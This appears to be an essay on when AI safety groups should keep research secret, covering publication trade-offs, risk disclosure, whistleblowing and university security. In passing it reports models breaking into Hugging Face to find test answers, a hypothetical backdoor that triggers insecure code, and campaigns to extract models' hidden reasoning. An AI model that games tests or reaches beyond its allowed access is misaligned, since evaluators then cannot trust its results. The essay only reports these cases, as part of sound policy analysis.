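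The direction of the effect probably carries over to safety research, since safety researchers also build on each other's results. Secrecy may even do more harm in a field of a few hundred to a few thousand people than in a large one. Suppose each researcher who knows of a finding has a one in 1,000 chance of building on it. In a field of 100,000 people, about 100 would do so, and hiding the finding from 90% of the field would still leave about ten. In a field of 1,000, only about one person would build on it even if everyone knew, and if only ten insiders know, there is a 99% chance that none of them will.

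On the other hand, it is easier to know everybody in a small field. If a group could pick ten people who each had a 10% chance of building on its finding, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them did. Telling all 1,000, if each had a 0.1% chance, would give about 63%. Sharing with the right ten would achieve as much as publication, at far less risk. Millidge and the defenders of trusted networks disagree largely about whether anyone can choose those ten. The result for war contractors suggests that this is sometimes possible when everyone knows who needs the invention. The mouse study is a reason for doubt when the best use of a discovery isn't yet clear, which is usual in a young field.

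A safety group that hides a training technique does so partly to prevent follow-up work. The loss that Gross found therefore hurts the group's aims only to the extent that the lost work would have improved safety. If the technique only saves computing power, the finding suggests that hiding it can delay developers by a few years, unless they discover it themselves. If the group hides a study of how mechanisms form during training, much of the lost work would have been other people's safety research. Millidge thought this loss made secrecy especially harmful to alignment, because capabilities researchers already share their results, get quicker feedback from experiments and outnumber safety researchers.

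### When secrecy hides a risk

So far the costs have fallen on the group itself and its field. Secrecy can also hide a danger from people who would suffer from it. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (2025), describe how AI companies could do this, drawing on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. They divide the practices into four kinds:

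| Practice | Hypothetical example at an AI company |
|---|---|
| Influencing what research people do | Managers cancel a test that might show the model deceiving its users |
| Controlling who sees the results | The test goes ahead, but only two executives may read the report |
| Influencing which evidence people trust | The company pays for a study that casts doubt on an outside critic |
| Avoiding acknowledgement of the risk | Staff call repeated failures "unexpected outputs" |

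An infohazard policy controls who sees research results, so the same rules can hide a dangerous technique or an embarrassing failure. A cancelled test is even harder to detect than a withheld result, because it leaves no report.

Some ordinary habits of secrecy keep knowledge of risks from being written down. Conjecture asked staff to share secrets by speaking rather than writing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because a court may later read the documents. The motives are quite different, but both practices leave investigators with no written record. A safety group could write down what it knows about risks and store the records securely, even if it discusses techniques only aloud.

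Voluntary openness is only a partial remedy, because a company can choose to release what makes it look good. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most of what people know about developers' practices comes from the developers' deliberate disclosures. Ezell and Bucknall therefore discuss seven kinds of policy, including outside risk assessments, limits on confidentiality, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory experiments and expanded legal privileges. The privileges would presumably let a company investigate a risk without producing evidence against itself. This would encourage research but could also keep the results private, which would work against the limits on confidentiality.

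Small safety groups have less power to harm the public than the companies in these examples, but the same concern applies to them because they ask donors and governments to act on their warnings. Jessica Taylor complained that MIRI's leaders withheld the evidence people needed to judge such claims. When a group says it knows something alarming but can't say what, it is asking for the kind of trust that Millidge thought people give too easily.

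### Disclosing a danger without the technique

An organisation can often disclose a danger without revealing the technique it used to find it. Suppose its interpretability team uses a secret method to discover that a popular open model writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain bank. The team can tell the developer and then publish the model's name, the trigger and the failure rate. Anyone can then confirm the result by running the model, which makes the warning more convincing than a claim that depends on the team's reputation.

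The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, makes a similar division in its information sharing. Its *FMF Information Sharing* covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company can report that its model can help with a cyberattack without explaining how it trained the model.

When a danger is harder to separate from the technique, a group can give different people different amounts of detail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants favoured sharing general insights widely and reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal safe harbours for people who report risks, because organisations may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*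 (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to governments and to each other, with independent experts advising both. An expert who has seen the withheld information could then tell the public whether a warning is justified.

Suppose the team finds that models trained with its new starting values lose their safety training more easily. A public warning that mentioned starting values would reveal the technique, and a vaguer one would help little. The team could show everything to a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which could repeat the experiment and ask developers in confidence whether they use anything similar. Asking only about starting values would hint at the technique, so the institute would have to ask about several techniques at once. If a large developer already uses it, there is little left to protect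 and users need the warning. If nobody does, the team has time to look for a fix before deciding whether to publish.

This only works if the group's leaders want to disclose the danger. Millidge warned that leaders could use infohazard rules to threaten whistleblowers or to stop staff from sharing information with each other. In 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the risks of advanced AI. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority about breaches of the act, but many dangers don't involve breaking any law. A group can do more by stating in its policy and its nondisclosure agreements that reporting a danger to a named outside body does not count as a leak.

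*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a possible limit on disclosure in inspections of AI developers. Employees could give inspectors a general description of a possible violation and enough information to investigate it, but could hand over models, data or code only through a system that kept them confidential. This would protect files well but would do less for an idea that fits in a sentence, so a safety group also needs a recipient that it trusts to keep such an idea secret and that can act on the report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) identifies attracting reports and processing them as the two problems a whistleblower office must solve.

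Siloing can defeat reporting arrangements, because employees can't report problems they don't know about. Someone who sees only the training code may not know that a colleague's tests found a serious failure. At least one person outside the leadership should therefore be able to read the risk findings from every secret project, even if they never learn how the techniques work.

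## When secrecy is worth its cost for a university-sized project

In most academic safety projects, one or a few people study a small or openly available model. They have no infohazard coordinator or outside reviewers, and copying all of a company's secrecy measures would leave them little time for research. Before adopting any of these measures, they need to know whether they have anything worth hiding.

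### The case for not bothering

One commenter who works in computer security argued that raising security standards across the alignment field would be a waste of time, because researchers who make AI more capable get their ideas from openly published papers and hardly ever from stolen trade secrets. Alignment groups also produce only "a fraction of a fraction" of the relevant insights, so a thief would have little reason to start with them. The commenter didn't expect this to change as AGI got closer. They held this view even though they would have loved their own field to matter more for alignment.

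The claim about papers was more reliable when the leading companies published more. Google DeepMind now holds some papers back for six months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the companies behind the most capable models now reveal the least about those models, including how they trained them, according to *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (News, 2026), which relays a report by Axios.

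AI start-ups publish very little in journals or as preprints. John Ioannidis of Stanford and his team searched for papers led by any of 317 AI companies that had been worth over $1 billion while still private. 许 (2026) reported in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* that more than half had never led one, and that the 317 together accounted for about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. Of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, eight had led five or more papers. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies often announce their work, and it doesn't show whether the companies used to publish more.

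AI companies have little reason to publish their methods. Google described the transformer in a 2017 paper and applied for patents on parts of it, but as one researcher pointed out, nobody pays Google to use it. Developers of open models such as Moonshot and MiniMax still explain a good deal about how they build them, so engineers at other companies have plenty to read.

If engineers get their ideas from public papers, a small group has reason to be careful about publishing, because its own paper is the most likely way for its training trick to reach them. A useful public paper also becomes more valuable to everyone else as the leading companies publish less.

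Thefts, or at least accusations of theft, have become more common. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk, against the terms of service, to improve its own model. In the autumn, OpenAI said it had shut down a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and attributed the campaign partly to people linked to Moonshot, according to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026).

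Companies are making these claims about their competitors. If the claims are true, stolen material matters more than the commenter thought, but the copying went through the companies' own products. Nobody had to break into a safety group, and better laptop security at universities would not have prevented it.

Theft can also matter when it saves little time. A researcher who studied Soviet nuclear espionage concluded that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years anyway, but that spying probably sped up the work and even this slight gain may have been strategically important. The researcher expected spying to matter less in AI if progress comes mainly from using more computing power, because a spy can't steal a data centre.

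The commenter was probably right that alignment groups contribute a tiny share of capability insights, but that average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular paper. Safety researchers developed RLHF, which was later used in ChatGPT. Two interpretability researchers who considered what their field should publish expected a few publication decisions to account for most of the impact. A group that has published five minor results without doing harm therefore can't conclude that a major one would also be harmless.

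So the commenter has a good argument against expensive security at a small group, but not against thinking before publishing.

### When publication helps the defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether publishing AI research does more to help people misuse the technology or help others protect themselves. OpenAI had recently delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. Critics of that decision borrowed their arguments from the debate in computer security about disclosing software flaws.

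Attackers gain from a publication if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it otherwise. Defenders gain if it tells them something new and they can do something about it, which varies a great deal between fields:

| What someone publishes | What defenders can do |
|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Write a patch, often within weeks, and send it to users automatically |
| A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replace the locks by hand |
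| Research that helps people make a virus for which vaccines are very hard to develop | Often very little |
| A design for a uranium centrifuge | Nothing, since it doesn't help anyone build a better bunker |

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI research would often be harder to defend against than software flaws, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. They didn't weigh the other benefits of open science, so a paper that would make security worse may still be worth publishing.

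Their analysis concerns deliberate attacks, but they suggest it can also cover people who use research carelessly. For capability leakage, developers who want more capable AI correspond to the attackers, and safety researchers correspond to the defenders. A report that a popular open model has a hidden backdoor mostly helps defenders, who can retrain the model or stop using it. A faster training method helps defenders much less.

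Some safety tools help attackers as well as defenders. Researchers built both Grover, a model that writes fake news, and a detector for its articles. When they removed every article the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, and anyone with a copy of the detector could filter their output the same way. A group that builds a detector might therefore publish its design and test results but keep the trained version private.

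Developers gain most from a published result when they are skilled enough to apply it but not to have discovered it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". For the interpretability team's 30% saving, a hobbyist with two graphics cards is probably below the zone, and the largest companies may be above it because their own engineers could find the trick. A well-funded start-up is more likely to be in it. The idea alone would be enough for a strong engineering team, while working code would also help people who could not have written it.

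### A rule for deciding

A team should withhold a result if

q × r × L × H > C

Here q is the probability that the result would make large models more capable, and r is how much secrecy lowers the probability that the result spreads. L is the number of months until others find the result anyway (in the earlier rule for countermeasures, L was the harm of a leak). H is the harm from each month that developers have the improvement early, and C is the safety work and effort lost to secrecy.

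H and C have to be in the same unit, such as researcher-weeks of safety work. An H of 100 means that 100 extra researcher-weeks would be just enough to make up for developers having the improvement a month early.

Suppose r is 0.5, L is four months, H is 100 researcher-weeks and C is 10. All these numbers are invented. For two results that differ only in q, the rule gives:

| Result | q | Harm that secrecy prevents | Decision | H at which the decision changes |
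|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study of a small open model | 0.01 | 2 weeks | Publish | 500 |
| Training speed-up | 0.3 | 60 weeks | Withhold | About 17 |

With these numbers, secrecy is worthwhile if q is above 5%. Most academic safety papers are probably well below that, since they neither propose nor imply a change to how people build models. The interpretability team's trick might be above it. If the team thinks the trick has a 10% chance of working in large models, secrecy prevents an expected 20 weeks of harm and loses 10 weeks.

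Millidge's four conditions for calling an idea infohazardous fit the same rule. Evidence that the idea works at scale and beats a typical conference paper would make q high. An idea that is new to the field has a longer L, and an idea that doesn't help safety has a lower C. Millidge requires all four conditions at once, but under the rule a long L can make up for a moderate q.

C, the loss caused by secrecy, deserves as much thought as the danger. It includes the criticism a team doesn't get, the papers others can't build on and, at a university, the effect on students' careers. If publishing a finding would save other safety researchers 90 weeks of work, C rises from 10 to 100, and even the training speed-up should be published unless H is above about 167.

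Teams also have more than two options. The interpretability team could publish its study of how mechanisms form and leave out the starting values. Suppose this costs only three weeks, because most of the science still reaches its readers, and r is 0.4 instead of 0.5. The net benefit in researcher-weeks, compared with publishing everything, is:

| q | Leave out the starting values | Withhold the whole paper |
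|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.4 | −8 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 45 | 50 |

The team does best to publish the most harmless result in full, withhold the paper on the most dangerous one, and leave out the starting values for those in between. But leaving out the values achieves little if engineers can work them out from the observation about the sluggish parameters. With an r of 0.1, the benefit at a q of 0.1 falls from 13 weeks to one. To test whether engineers can work out the values, the team can show the shortened draft to a good engineer who doesn't know the trick and ask how they would speed up the training.

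### Why people disagree about the answer

A team can improve its estimate of q by searching the literature or trying the trick on a model ten times larger. Nobody can measure H, and people's guesses differ enormously.

H is less abstract when converted into how much earlier AGI would arrive. If 1,000 people work on AI safety, they do about 4,300 researcher-weeks of work a month. If the field loses a month of work when AGI arrives a month earlier, an H of 100 means that having one improvement a month early brings AGI forward by about 2% of a month, or 17 hours.

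On the same assumptions, the speed-up is worth withholding if having it a month early would bring AGI forward by more than about three hours. For the study of the small open model, the threshold is three and a half days. Someone who guesses one hour for each result should therefore publish both, while someone who agrees about everything else but guesses a week should publish neither.

Both guesses leave out most of what people care about. Someone who thinks AGI would probably kill everyone if it came too soon will set H far higher than lost research time alone would justify. If they instead expect AGI to cure diseases, they may think a month's delay would lead to more deaths, which could make H negative. Two researchers can therefore agree on what a draft reveals and give opposite advice about publishing it.

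In one discussion of interpretability research, a participant doubted that even an influential independent writer on AI had accounted for more than 1% of progress in capabilities, and thought the figure was probably below 0.1%. Another replied that almost no individual accounts for that much, but that publishing norms might change the speed of progress by around 10%. These views are compatible. If 1,000 decisions together make a difference of 10%, each makes a difference of 0.01% on average, and each also burdens the team that makes it. Adding the decisions together adds up the burdens as well as the benefits, so it doesn't make secrecy more worthwhile.

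### How long until others find it

Researchers often justify publishing a risky result by saying that another group will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should ignore this consideration and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

A group can be right to publish only because other groups are about to. Suppose several university groups are close to finding the same trick, which has a q of 0.1. Each expects another to publish within a month, so it sets L to one, calculates that secrecy would lose ten weeks to prevent five weeks of harm, and publishes. If they all kept quiet, developers might take a year to find the trick themselves, so L would be 12 and secrecy would prevent 60 weeks of harm.

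Shevlane and Dafoe account for the chance that the people who would use the knowledge could discover it themselves. A reasonable compromise is to set L to the time developers would need to discover it, assuming other safety groups follow the same rule. If a team knows that another group is about to publish, it can ask that group to wait. If the group refuses, the shorter L applies, and there is little point in holding back alone.

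There are no good data on how long a single training trick stays exclusive. The nearest public figure is for whole models and comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch calculated the lag for each day by finding the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag was six months on a stricter test, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher than that of the closed model it was catching up with.

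The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and an estimate of about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

Even these figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and one analysis found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies also keep some of their strongest models private, and Epoch can rate only models with enough public results. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report from November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies can safely release their most capable internal models.

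More basically, the lag is a rough proxy for L because a developer can match a competitor's model without ever discovering how it was trained. It may catch up within four months by using more computing power, copying another model's answers or finding a different trick. It may also have discovered the competitor's trick years ago and still be behind for other reasons. Epoch also measures how quickly followers catch up with leaders, whereas a university team may have found something that the leaders don't know either.

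Many decisions don't require a precise value of L. If L is between three and seven months, secrecy about the training speed-up prevents between 45 and 105 weeks of harm, and secrecy about the small-model study prevents between 1.5 and 3.5. With a cost of 10, the team should withhold the speed-up and publish the study either way. The estimate of L matters for results between these two, because the q at which the decision changes falls from about 7% to 3% as L rises from three months to seven.

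### How long the secret has to last

Security measures protect a secret only until its owner releases it, so a measure can be worthwhile for some files on a laptop but not for others.

Suppose three people each have a 1% chance per year of leaking a secret, and their shared storage adds another 5% a year. If they plan to publish in three months, they have a 98% chance of keeping the secret until then. Storage with half the risk would raise this to 98.6%. For a secret that has to last ten years, the same improvement would raise the chance from 45% to 58%.

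A leak shortly before publication also does less damage. If it happens at a random time during the three months before publication, outsiders get the result six weeks early on average. With only a 2% chance of a leak, the expected head start is about one day. A team with a paper due in three months therefore needs little beyond ordinary good practice.

Private test sets need protection for much longer. A test of whether models deceive their users is useful only while developers haven't trained on the answers, and a group may want to use it for years. The questions have to stay private even after the group publishes a paper about the test. Such files can attract intruders who have no interest in the group's ideas, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face looking for test answers.

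Passwords and access keys need protection for as long as they work. They are usually easy to replace, but until then a thief can use them to reach whatever they protect. For example, a student who has published all their own results may still hold a key that gives access to a colleague's unpublished work.

Secrecy is most demanding when a project studies another organisation's unreleased model, because the owner decides how strict the secrecy must be and how long it lasts. A university group may have to accept such terms to study the newest models. As Xataka noted, companies now often give their most capable models first to users they trust. Google initially limited Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity workers.

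The terms can affect what the group may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* described negotiations in October 2026 between AI companies and the outside evaluators who would work inside them. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal would bar anyone working inside one company from also working at another, which could be a problem for a student with an internship elsewhere.

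Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Companies and evaluators can disagree about what counts as confidential, because the details a company wants to protect may be the ones readers need to judge how dangerous the model is. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators, which university groups will often be. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether the company had made major redactions.

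Before a student sees a company's model, the supervisor should agree with the company on what the student may publish. If the company refuses permission once the work is under way, it loses little, but the student may lose a thesis chapter.

### Working inside a university

Universities exist partly to publish, which makes long-term secrecy difficult. Examiners have to read a doctoral thesis, and the library then usually makes it public, although many universities let the author delay this for a year or more. Most doctorates can accommodate a four-month delay but not permanent secrecy about the student's main result, so anyone who expects a project to need permanent secrecy should give it to someone with a permanent job.

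Funders that require open access generally want everyone to be able to read the papers they paid for, but they don't expect a paper about every experiment, which leaves some room for secrecy. In the United States, export controls largely exempt research that the university intends to publish. A contract that restricts publication can end this exemption, and the university may then need a licence before it shares certain technology with foreign students. An informal decision to wait a few months before publishing is simpler than a signed agreement.

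The administrators of a shared computing cluster can usually read every file on it, and other users can often see the names of running jobs. If the interpretability team calls a job "new_init_30pct_faster", the name can reveal the finding to the whole department. In about an hour, the team can choose less revealing names, check that its folders aren't readable by everyone and delete old training runs from shared storage. These steps don't keep files secret from the administrators, so a group holding a company's model may need its own machine.

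Visiting students who are told a secret still know it after they leave, so the number of people who could leak it grows with each new group. Suppose five permanent members know a secret, and four visitors arrive at the start of each year. If each person has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, the five alone have a 90% chance of keeping it for two years. If they tell every visitor, the chance falls to 80%. Wherever visitors come from, it is usually better to give them a project that needs no secrets than to invite them into the group and then exclude them from its meetings. Their accounts should expire on the day they leave.

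In the United States, funders have added research-security rules of their own:

| Funder | What it requires |
|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Training for senior staff before they submit a proposal, from 2 December 2025; students, postdocs and other staff on funded projects have 60 days |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Training for new proposals, from 25 May 2026 |
| NASA | Training for new proposals, from 5 August 2026 |

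The NSF rules come from Ohio State University's *New research security training requirement for NSF projects*, the NIH date from George Washington University's *Research Security Training*, and the NASA date from the University of Maine's *Training for Research Security*. George Washington University gives an earlier NSF deadline of 10 October 2025 and requires the training every year, so researchers should check with their own university.

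Senior staff also have to certify that they don't belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", according to Utah State University's *National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Anyone who belongs to one cannot submit a proposal to the NSF.

Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding have broader duties. They need a research-security programme that covers cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls, according to Mondaq. In September 2025, COGR, an association of research universities, still listed the cybersecurity standards and the travel training as pending. More rules may follow, because Congress was considering further measures in February 2026, according to AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats* (2026).

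These rules mainly address foreign interference in federally funded research. A team can comply with all of them and still publish a technique for training models that every AI company would want, because the security training doesn't cover which results might speed up AI. Small groups do benefit in practice, because a large university probably has a research-security office that can help with travel, contracts and suspicious emails at no cost to the project.

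### What every project should do

A small group can adopt a few habits without first deciding whether its work is dangerous:

1. Use hardware login keys, encrypt laptops and install updates promptly.
2. Keep code and drafts in private repositories until release, and remove people's access on the day they leave.
3. Keep passwords and access keys out of the code, and give each key access only to what it needs.
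4. Guess q before starting a project and again before submitting the paper, and write down the reason in a sentence or two.
5. Agree on one experienced person outside the team to ask about doubtful results.
6. Otherwise publish, with the code.

For a team of three, the login keys cost about $300 including spares, and the rest takes perhaps a day to set up. The private repositories would be worth having even if nobody cared about capability leakage, because they also keep unfinished work from being scooped.

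The guess about q is most useful before the project starts. One experienced interpretability researcher thought that research which could directly do harm if published is probably not worth doing. A student who changes topic before starting might lose a few weeks of reading, but one who changes two years later could lose the doctorate.

The same researcher thought that newcomers worry about this far too much. Ten minutes on the question is plenty for someone doing a first project without a mentor. They are unlikely to produce good research, let alone a real capability advance by accident, and will gain more from learning the methods and getting criticism.

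A group should go beyond these habits only when it has a specific reason:

| Trigger | What to add | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| A result may make large models cheaper or more capable, with a q above about 5% | Tell nobody new except the outside adviser, and compare a delay with leaving out details | On a review date set in advance, or when someone else publishes it |
| The group holds another organisation's secrets | A separate machine and accounts, plus whatever the contract requires | When the owner agrees or releases the material |
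| The group has a test set that must stay private | Keep the answers off shared platforms and away from outside AI assistants | When the group retires the test |
| Somebody seems to be targeting the group, for instance with tailored phishing emails | Tell the university's security staff and replace passwords and keys | When the staff have found and closed the way in |

The 5% threshold comes from the invented numbers above, so a group with a different H or C should calculate its own. The review date matters because people rarely remember to end secrecy that no longer bothers them.

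The interpretability team meets the first trigger. It estimates a 10% chance that its trick works in large models, consults its adviser, and shows a shortened draft to an engineer down the corridor, who doesn't guess the starting values. The team submits the paper without those values and schedules a review for four months later. If a large company publishes the same trick before then, the team can release the values that day, and the student who found them can include them in the thesis.
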